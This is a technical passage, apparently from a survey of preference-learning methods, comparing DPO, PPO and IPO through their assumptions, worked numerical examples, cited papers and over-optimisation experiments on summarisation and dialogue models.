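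At β = 0.1, a two-point lead in implicit reward requires the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Small changes per token are enough to produce this growth, because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If both responses are 100 tokens long, each preferred token's probability has to rise by about 10% and each rejected token's has to fall by about 10%.

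### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier as the true reward and also to label the preference pairs, always marking the more positive continuation as preferred. They made 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy.

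DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly, with no learned reward model.

The second comparison matters more for over-optimisation, because PPO was given the true reward and had no reward-model errors to exploit. Over-optimisation therefore can't explain why it did worse than DPO, which had the same objective and less information. Most likely, the PPO implementations the team used didn't get close to the best policy. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on a small model in 2023, but it provides little evidence about which method works better with a flawed reward.

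The team then used tasks with human preferences and models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature, although the team had barely tuned DPO's β. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt mentioned conciseness and 47% when it didn't, so the prompt's wording changed the winner. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

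Rafailov and colleagues had no useful PPO comparison for dialogue. They tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a setting at which it beat the untuned base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better. Its win rate fell slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was over-optimisation but did not settle the question.

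### Preferences that no scores fit

The equivalence argument assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the comparisons determine the reward, that the policy can express the best solution, and that both methods reach it. If all four assumptions held, DPO and PPO would arrive at the same policy for the same β, and neither could over-optimise more than the other. DPO would also learn any mistake that a reward model would learn from the same comparisons. An explanation of why one method over-optimises more therefore has to identify an assumption that fails.

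When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and PPO make the same errors. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 75%, which no set of scores can reproduce. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores put A 0.72 above B and B 0.72 above C, which predicts 67%, 67% and 81%. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, each gap is 1 point, which predicts 88% for A over C. A reward model and a DPO policy that can both express any scores will learn the same ones, because they minimise the same loss. DPO and PPO then share an optimal policy, but it is optimal for scores that don't match people's preferences.

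The sentiment experiment also violated this premise. Under Bradley-Terry, a labeller sometimes chooses the worse of two similar responses, whereas the classifier always chose the more positive one, however small the difference. DPO still performed well, so good results do not require the premise. IPO starts from deterministic labels like these.

### Too few comparisons to determine the reward

Comparisons determine the difference in reward between two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. If labellers only compare A with B and C with D, the data don't show whether A is better than C. A reward model and a DPO policy both have to generalise to rank A against C, and they may do it differently. The extreme case is a response that labellers never compared with any other.

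Even with every response connected, a finite dataset gives only an estimate of the reward. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, worked out how the resulting loss of true reward shrinks with more data. They assumed that rewards are linear functions of d_R fixed features and that log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, linear functions of d_P features. With n comparisons, the losses are proportional to

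two-stage method (a reward model, then reinforcement learning): √(d_R/n)

DPO: d_P/(βn)

These expressions show only how the errors scale, because they leave out constants, logarithms, a factor for how well the data cover the features, and a further loss that the KL penalty causes in both methods.

With 100 features for each and β = 1, the two expressions are equal at 100 comparisons. At 10,000 comparisons they are 0.1 for the two-stage method and 0.01 for DPO. If β is 0.1, they are equal at 10,000 comparisons instead. So a large dataset favours DPO, and a small one favours a separate reward model, especially if the reward needs fewer features than the policy. Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have more dimensions than there are comparisons, which favours the reward model. They also note that tuning β to minimise DPO's total loss gives √(d_P/n), in which case the method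 with fewer features to learn has the advantage. However, real networks aren't linear, and their parameter counts are a poor guide to the number of features that matter.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that a policy has more to learn from the comparisons than a reward model does, even when the two are the same size. A reward model only has to score complete responses, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so the best probability for the first token depends on how well every possible continuation would score and how likely the reference policy is to produce each one. DPO has to learn all of this from the comparisons. The two-stage method uses the comparisons only to learn the scores, and can learn the rest from the policy's own samples, which are much cheaper than human labels.

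DPO can provably have a larger error than a separate reward model when responses are two tokens long and the first token's contribution to the reward depends on only k of d features. With n training examples, the reward model's squared error can fall to roughly k log d / n, while DPO's is at least proportional to d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

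This result is weaker than it looks because reaching the lower error requires restricting the reward model to k features. That restriction becomes impractical to compute as d grows, and the ordinary reward-model loss doesn't include it. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical alternative that penalises large weights, but its error bound is weaker, at √(k log d / n). Their lower bound for DPO applies once n is around d² or more, where the practical method's guarantee is no better than DPO's.

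They found some experimental support for the general idea by training GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model predicted preferences more accurately when data were scarce.

### Policies and reward models with limited range

The derivation assumed that the policy can take any set of probabilities. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no available policy matches the true reward, DPO finds the implicit reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. It weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so these frequencies affect which errors remain unless a perfect match exists.

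Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. All three are equally likely at the start, where θ = 0. Raising the probability of B relative to C requires increasing θ, which lowers the probability of A.

Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between B and C. People prefer B 73% of the time, so DPO raises θ until B's implicit reward is one point above C's. At β = 1 this happens at about θ = 1:

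| | A (reward 3) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs B and C | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Best policy available at β = 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

People prefer A to B, but the trained policy produces B about seven times as often as A, and its average reward is lower than the starting policy's. The example already assumes unlimited comparisons with labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so more data wouldn't help. A better optimiser wouldn't help either, because this policy already minimises the DPO loss. The starting policy gives all three responses equal probability, so missing coverage isn't the cause.

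The two-stage method would find the policy in the last row. With unlimited data, even the rare comparisons involving A are enough for a reward model to learn A's score. Reinforcement learning then maximises the policy's average reward minus the KL penalty. By that measure, the result can't be worse than the starting policy, which is always available and has no KL penalty. When the policy is limited, both methods involve a compromise, but the two-stage method's is based on average reward, while DPO's is based on how well the policy predicts the comparisons in the dataset.

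The policy in the example has one adjustable number, far fewer than any language model has, and the general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues applies only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. They also tested a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and penalises offsets that would change which policy is best. In the example, offsets of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C help to fit B's wins over C, so the policy no longer has to lower A to fit them.

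They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. It's hard to tell how much of AuxDPO's gain comes from fixing the problem in the example, because an offset for every training response could also absorb noise in the labels. The experiment also didn't include PPO.

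A separate reward model can have too little range as well, and then theory favours DPO. Shi and colleagues worked through the combinations, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best solution | The methods tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | The two-stage method is at least as good | Either can win |

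In both "at least as good" cases, they prove that one method is strictly better in some examples. When the reward model can't express the true reward, its errors carry over into reinforcement learning, while DPO directly learns a policy that it can express. Nika and colleagues found the same advantage in their linear setting. A reward model with too few features causes a loss that no amount of data can remove, but with DPO, a developer can shrink the corresponding loss by lowering β as the dataset grows.

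Fresh data doesn't always help DPO when the policy is limited. Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO is no better than offline DPO, and both do worse than the two-stage method. But when the reward model and the policy are both limited and can express exactly the same rewards, offline DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well, and online DPO can do better than both.

They tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and comparing online DPO with the two-stage method. The two-stage method performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward for reinforcement learning. DPO performed better when they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, and also when they limited both models. These results agree with the theory, but they come from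 one small model and one dataset, with three random seeds.

Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the 2023 sentiment experiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, since PPO with the true reward also lost to DPO.

### Training that doesn't reach the optimum

The sentiment experiment fits better with a failure of the last premise, that both methods reach their optimum. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that PPO might not reach its optimum because its updates can be very noisy without an estimate of β log Z(x), a term that cancels in DPO and doesn't affect PPO's best policy. A value network can supply that estimate, but is difficult to train.

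Online DPO can also do worse than the two-stage method in a setting where theory predicts a tie. Shi and colleagues compared the two with no frozen layers and a perfect reward model, and the two-stage method gained a clear advantage as they increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4. Their explanation is that online DPO's updates only approximate those of the KL-penalised objective, and the approximation gets worse as reward differences grow.

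Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition, which concerns the reference policy. For every pair in the data,

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

This condition holds exactly when the best policy for the KL-penalised objective gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It can fail when the reference policy gives the rejected response a much higher probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.01 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one, and the preferred response's reward is one point higher. The left-hand side is −3.9. At β = 1 the right-hand side is −1, so the condition fails, and under the best policy the rejected response is still about 18 times as likely as the preferred one. At β = 0.1 the right-hand side is −10, so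 the condition holds, and the preferred response is about 440 times as likely as the rejected one.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and the KL-penalised objective have different solutions whenever the condition fails, but their equations don't support this. With enough labels that follow Bradley-Terry, the DPO loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals the true reward gap, and the policy with that gap is also optimal for the KL-penalised objective. In the example at β = 1, both methods would favour the rejected response by 18 to 1. The condition only identifies pairs that this shared solution ranks wrongly. DPO does overshoot the true gap if every pair has one label and so looks unanimous, but that can happen with any reference policy.

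Their warning about the loss holds up better. A low loss doesn't mean that the policy now favours the preferred response. If β = 1 and the policy in the example moves until the rejected response is only 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05. A developer watching the loss would think the policy had learned to favour the preferred response.

Yang and colleagues add that the shrinking weight in DPO's gradient can trap policies in this region. The weight shrinks more at higher β. By the time the two responses in the example are equally likely, it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02 at β = 1, but only to 0.40 at β = 0.1. Trapping is therefore a plausible worry at high β, but much less of one at low β.

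The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation, requires a larger gap between the two responses before the loss becomes small. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 25.1% to 26.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.9% to 32.6%. Both benchmarks score responses to real users' queries. The scores don't show whether the gains came from pairs that failed the condition, since a larger required gap could have helped on other pairs too.

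## IPO and the argument from certain preferences

When all the recorded labels on a pair agree, DPO has no finite target for the gap between the two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that its KL penalty then does not affect the result of training, however strong the penalty is. They designed IPO so that the penalty would still have an effect in this case.

### One objective, two choices of Ψ

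Their starting point is a general objective called ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi:

maximise (average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))) − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here y comes from the policy being trained, and y′ comes from the source of the dataset's responses. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. It determines how much a given increase in the probability that y is preferred to y′ adds to the objective.

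For any Ψ, this objective is a reward with a KL penalty, like PPO's. The reward g(y) is the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) over the responses y′, and the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(g(y)/τ).

If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), the objective has the same solution as PPO and DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P(y preferred to y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Taking log-odds reverses the logistic function and leaves r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't change which policy is best.

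IPO sets Ψ to the identity, Ψ(q) = q, so the reward is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from the data source. This reward does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption, because every response has an average win probability even when preferences are cyclic.

The log-odds and identity functions differ most when preferences are nearly unanimous. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Under the identity, the same changes add 0.1 and 0.009.

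### How certainty cancels the penalty

If people always prefer y to y′, the log-odds of that preference are infinite, and so is the difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero. Increasing τ doesn't change this, because an infinite reward difference divided by any finite τ is still infinite. IPO uses the identity function instead of log-odds, which keeps rewards between 0 and 1, so τ always has an effect.

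Few human preferences are certain, but small samples often make them look that way. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against confusing a preference that everyone shares with one that a single person recorded. DPO's loss is the same in both cases, even though only the shared preference implies an infinite ratio between the two responses. When only one person has recorded a preference, more labels are needed.

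### The IPO loss

A developer could optimise the identity objective by reinforcement learning, using the average win probability as the reward. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid that cost, so they derived a loss on the comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues had done for DPO. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of one response over another:

h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))

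For the best policy, h(y, y′) equals (g(y) − g(y′))/τ for every pair of responses. Training can therefore minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

The win probabilities g are unknown, but the loss can use the recorded labels instead, which are 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. For a single pair, the average label generally differs from g(y) − g(y′). But h is a difference of two terms, each depending on one response, and the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. The discrepancies therefore cancel in the average over all pairs, and using labels changes the loss only by a constant.

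Each record then counts twice, once in each order. In one order the target for h(y_w, y_l) is 1/τ, and in the other it is 0. The two squared errors combine into a single one with the target halfway between:

IPO loss for one pair: (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

In the same notation, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh(y_w, y_l)). It keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss rises once h passes 1/(2τ).

### Two responses and an even reference policy

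Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and the first wins a share p of the comparisons. For DPO, the log-odds of the first response at the minimum are log(p/(1 − p))/β. For IPO, a share p of the labels have the target 1/(2τ) and the rest have −1/(2τ), so the minimum is at their average, (p − 0.5)/τ. These are the probabilities of the first response after training:

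| First response wins | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.4 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99998 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99999 | about 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.993 |

In the last row, β has no effect on DPO, while τ still controls IPO. In the other rows, both coefficients have an effect because the dataset contains some disagreement.

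Comparing the two methods at β = τ = 0.1 exaggerates the difference between them. When p is near 0.5, the log-odds are about four times the distance of p from 0.5, so DPO at β = 0.4 moves the policy about as far as IPO at τ = 0.1. These two columns are identical at 60% and still similar at 75%. They differ substantially only when preferences are close to certain, which is where the choice of Ψ matters.

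### The published examples

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on small problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In the first problem, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. They trained a policy with one adjustable number per response for 18,000 steps, ten times for each setting. DPO ended up always choosing A at every penalty strength τ they tried, while IPO kept some probability on the other responses when the penalty was strong. With a uniform reference policy, the policy that minimises the IPO loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at τ = 1, and 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1.

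The IPO paper suggests that a second case is more common in practice. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will never win, and DPO pushes their probability to zero even if they have lost only one comparison. The paper's example dataset for this case doesn't show this. It contains one win for A over B and one for B over A, but no comparison with C, so neither DPO's nor IPO's loss depends on C's probability. Adding a comparison that C loses to A does show it. DPO's loss then keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero, while IPO's minimum leaves C at 0.23 for τ = 1 and 0.003 for τ = 0.1.

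In the last example, the fourth of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but beats the third and fourth only 25% of the time each. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure. This explanation doesn't work if every pair appears equally often, because Bradley-Terry scores fitted to such data always rank responses by total wins, so the policy that minimises DPO's loss would also favour the fourth response. The difference probably came from the sampled comparisons or the training run.

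### Why a separate reward model might escape

PPO has the same target as DPO, so certain preferences should harm it just as much. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that in practice they don't, because reward models underfit. When every pair looks unanimous, the best-fitting rewards are infinite, but training never reaches them, and developers often regularise the reward model as well. The rewards therefore stay finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy.

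Suppose the reward model's training stops when the preferred response scores three points higher. If the reference policy chooses each response half the time, the best policy chooses the preferred one 95% of the time at β = 1 and 73% at β = 3, so the penalty again keeps the policy closer to the reference. But at β = 0.1, it still almost always chooses that response.

DPO's implicit reward can also stop at a lead of three points, which would give the same policy. So a separate reward model helps only if developers fit it less closely than they would fit a DPO policy. This is easier with PPO because they can stop reward-model training early and still optimise the policy for as long as they like. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

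### Early stopping and label smoothing

The argument is about where DPO's loss is lowest, and real training stops before it gets there. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting. The two-response example shows by how much. If the first response always wins and the policy learns by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, its probability is:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
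|---|---|---|---|
| After 10,000 steps | 0.9996 | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| After 1,000,000 steps | about 1 − 10⁻²³ | 0.99995 | 0.81 |
| In the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At β = 10, a hundred times more training raises the probability only from 0.73 to 0.81. The penalty strength therefore matters a great deal in any run of practical length, even though it does not affect the limit.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, also confirm that with one label per pair, the minimum of DPO's loss doesn't depend on the reference policy, while IPO's does. They add that trained DPO models still reflect the reference policy, more so at higher β, and attribute this to early stopping, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and other limits on training.

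Hu and colleagues prove that these limits can break DPO's equivalence to the KL-penalised objective. In a test with three responses, they added the same weight penalty to DPO and to the KL-penalised objective with the true reward. Both gave practically the same policy without the penalty, but the policies moved further apart as the penalty grew. IPO's derivation also assumes an unrestricted policy, so early stopping can undermine its guarantee.

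Early stopping also requires a reliable signal for when to stop. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and found that its win rate began to fall while the loss on held-out comparisons was still improving, so a developer who relied on that loss would have stopped too late.

Label smoothing is a more direct way to give DPO a finite target. The developer assumes that each recorded preference is wrong with some probability ε, and weights the loss accordingly. The loss on a unanimous pair then has its minimum at h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β. In the two-response example with ε = 0.1, this gives the preferred response a probability of 0.90 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.44, the second of which matches IPO at τ = 0.1. The argument from certain preferences therefore supports changing DPO's labels or its loss, but doesn't show that the new loss has to be IPO's.

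### Squared and logistic loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) makes a different case for IPO's squared loss, based on its curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The paper proves an upper bound on the KL divergence between the best policy and the trained one. The bound is tighter when the loss has more curvature and when the data cover the best policy's responses well.

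Curvature matters because training never minimises a loss exactly. Suppose DPO has reached βh = 7.3 on a unanimous pair. The loss is about 0.0007, so doubling h lowers it by less than that. Two policies can therefore be very far apart but have almost the same loss. Agarwal and colleagues write the squared loss as (βh − 1)², which is IPO with τ = β/2, up to a constant factor. If this loss is within 0.0007 of its minimum, βh must be within 0.03 of its target of 1.

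The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while the curvature of DPO's logistic loss shrinks exponentially as h grows. The theorem also assumes that some available policy matches the preferences. The logistic loss has an advantage here because it fits Bradley-Terry preferences, while the squared loss fits preferences whose probability rises linearly with the difference in reward. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the linear model is less realistic.

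They compared the losses by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, trying β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. They reported the logistic loss at β = 0.1, where it did best, and the squared loss at β = 0.5, since β had little effect on its results. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries against those of the starting model. Summary quality peaked at about 2,000 steps with both losses, then collapsed with the logistic loss and stayed stable with the squared loss.

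At the end of training, h averaged 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. At β = 0.1, an h of 73 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.9%, which is far more agreement than human labellers usually show. That fits the argument from certain preferences. However, stopping the DPO run at 2,000 steps would have avoided the collapse. The DPO run also had an effective penalty about ten times weaker, because by the rule for close preferences, the squared loss at β = 0.5 corresponds to DPO at β = 1. Agarwal and colleagues tested DPO at β = 1, but 0.1 gave better results.

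### A limit on the ratio, not on the distance

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO doesn't keep the policy close to the reference policy, as the KL penalty is supposed to. Its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so the loss can stay the same while the policy moves far from the reference.

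Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example of this in their appendix. The reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, but the data only compare A with B. If A always wins and τ = 1, both of these policies have an IPO loss of exactly zero:

| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.415 | 0.252 | 0.333 | 0.02 |
| Second policy | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.980 | 0.99 |

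IPO prevents one kind of over-optimisation, in which the probability ratio between the two responses in a pair grows without limit, but its loss doesn't stop both responses from losing probability to a third. The proof that IPO has a unique solution rules this out by assuming that the data source can produce every response that the reference policy can. No dataset of comparisons between long texts comes close to containing every possible response. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a separate term that rewards the policy for keeping the supervised fine-tuning data likely.

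### One target for every pair

IPO's target of 1/(2τ) is the same for every record, however strong the preference. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that this exaggerates weak preferences and understates strong ones. In units of τh, the target is always 0.5, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to a preference of 62%. IPO therefore moves the policy too far when the true preference is 55% and not far enough when it is 95%.

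This objection is correct for a policy that fits each record separately. But DPO gets no better information from a single label, and its target is infinite for both the 55% pair and the 95% pair. Both methods can recover the strength of a preference if the dataset contains many similar pairs and the policy generalises across them. IPO's target then averages (p − 0.5)/τ, which is 0.05/τ for a 55% preference and 0.45/τ for a 95% one.

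However, IPO barely distinguishes between near-certain preferences. Its target is 0.490/τ for a 99% preference and 0.499/τ for a 99.9% preference, while DPO's targets are 4.6/β and 6.9/β. A developer may care about the difference between 99% and 99.9% if the rejected responses are dangerous, but estimating it requires hundreds of labels on similar pairs. With fewer labels, DPO would mostly be fitting noise.

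Rho instead trains a reward model first and uses its scores to strengthen the signal from close pairs and weaken it from obvious ones. He reports that on Reddit summaries, with a 7-billion-parameter model, this beat DPO, IPO and a third method that adjusts β for each batch. However, it needs the separate reward model that DPO and IPO do without.

### Rankings that a finite target leaves in place

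A finite target can also leave the policy preferring the rejected response. If the reference policy's log-odds favour the rejected response by c, minimising IPO's loss on that pair reverses the ranking only if c is less than 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the limit is 5, so IPO can reverse the ranking even if the reference policy makes the rejected response up to 148 times as likely as the preferred one. At τ = 1 the limit is 0.5, which corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.6.

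Differences in likelihood between whole responses easily exceed these limits. If both responses are 100 tokens long and each token of the rejected one is 10% more likely than its counterpart in the preferred one, the rejected response starts out about 14,000 times as likely as the preferred one. After IPO with τ = 0.1 has reached its target, the rejected response is still about 93 times as likely.

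DPO has no such limit on unanimous pairs, but in practice it rarely corrects these rankings either. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs in their sample that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. They prove that DPO ranks a pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the 100-token example at β = 0.1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.33, and it has to fall further as c increases.

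A wrong ranking may not do any harm. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities, and people often prefer them, so some "wrong" rankings only reflect length. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Removing IPO's limit in order to correct more rankings could therefore make the responses worse.

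### When the reference policy is already good

Hu and colleagues also criticise both DPO and IPO. They consider any loss that, like these two, depends only on how the policy's probabilities for the two responses have changed relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Under fairly mild assumptions about the labels, they prove that minimising such a loss cannot improve the policy on the poor prompts without making it worse on the ideal ones.

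*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) explains that h is zero for every pair when the policy equals the reference policy, and that moving h away from zero can reduce both the DPO and IPO losses for almost any set of preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, and the reference policy already produces A 75% of the time and B 25%. DPO at β = 1 raises A's probability to 0.90, and IPO raises it to 0.79 at τ = 1 and 0.97 at τ = 0.1.

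Whether this is a fault depends on what the policy should do. Hu and colleagues want it to produce responses in proportion to people's preferences, which preserves variety. In another three-response test, the ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a very weak penalty for leaving the reference policy, DPO and IPO both converged on always giving the first response. Hu and colleagues' proposed loss recovered the ideal probabilities. It matches the preference proportions directly and adds a separate penalty for leaving the reference policy.

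If the aim is instead to give the best response as often as the KL penalty allows, moving from 0.75 to 0.90 is correct. PPO with a perfect reward model and β = 1 would do the same. The criticism therefore applies to maximising a KL-penalised reward, which PPO, DPO and IPO all do, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

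## Over-optimisation curves for DPO and IPO

DPO trains on a fixed dataset and never uses a reward model to score new text. As late as 2026, Reddy and colleagues argued that collecting the dataset in advance makes DPO less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, but the runs they labelled "DPO" used the IPO loss.

Experiments since 2024 show that DPO over-optimises. It is harder to say whether it does so less than PPO, because the main experiment didn't include PPO.

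### The main experiment

Most of the evidence comes from Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 scaling-law paper. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, each model made one pass through about 92,000 comparisons with one of three losses, at one of seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

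The losses were those of DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), another direct alignment algorithm. SLiC's loss for a pair is max(0, 1 − βh), where h is again the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss falls to zero as βh rises to 1, and stays at zero for larger values.

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with weak penalties did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 180 training steps at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate only reached its full value at step 150. Rafailov and colleagues measured only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may be somewhat earlier or later.

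At that point the model had not seen any comparison twice, so the decline can't come from repeated passes over the same data, which is how supervised models usually overfit. Summaries that appear in several comparisons could still have contributed, as they did with InstructGPT's reward model. But the timing makes it less likely that DPO's main problem was fitting individual labels too closely.

SLiC performed similarly to DPO, which also suggests that DPO's unlimited gap is not the main cause of the decline. If it were, SLiC should have done clearly better. Unlike SLiC's loss, IPO's rises again when the gap exceeds its target, so training shrinks an oversized gap, which may be what helps IPO.

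At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference policy than the larger models, had lower win rates, and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its win rate showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the reward model affects over-optimisation by PPO, while the size of the policy hardly does. In DPO and IPO, a single network is both the policy and the reward model, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

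With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so small differences between individual runs mean little. But the same rise and fall across losses and model sizes is unlikely to be chance. Rafailov and colleagues also found this pattern with DPO and SLiC in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, but they did not test IPO in that setting.

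They lacked the computing power for larger models. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, later trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on comparisons of Reddit summaries, making four passes over the data instead of one. They report that DPO was less robust to over-optimisation than their own variant, which strengthens the penalty on a response as its probability falls. So the problem persists at 8 billion parameters, but they didn't test IPO, so their comparison doesn't show whether its advantage lasts at that size.

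### Equal β is not an equal constraint

Rafailov and colleagues report that IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO "under the same constraint", meaning the same β. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they write the IPO loss as (βh − 1)², so τ is β/2. The same β then sets different targets for the two losses. These are the values of h at which training on a pair settles when β = 0.1:

| Share of labellers who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO |
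|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 22 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 |

DPO's target is always at least twice IPO's, and the difference grows as labellers agree more. We should therefore expect IPO to have a lower KL divergence at equal β, so a lower value isn't evidence that IPO makes better use of its movement away from the reference model.

A fairer comparison is the win rate at equal KL divergence. The experiment plots win rate against KL, so this comparison is possible where the curves overlap. But if IPO's runs end at a lower KL, they may show no decline simply because the policy never moved far enough to reach one. The near absence of over-optimisation at 6.9 billion parameters could come from IPO's loss or from the weaker settings.

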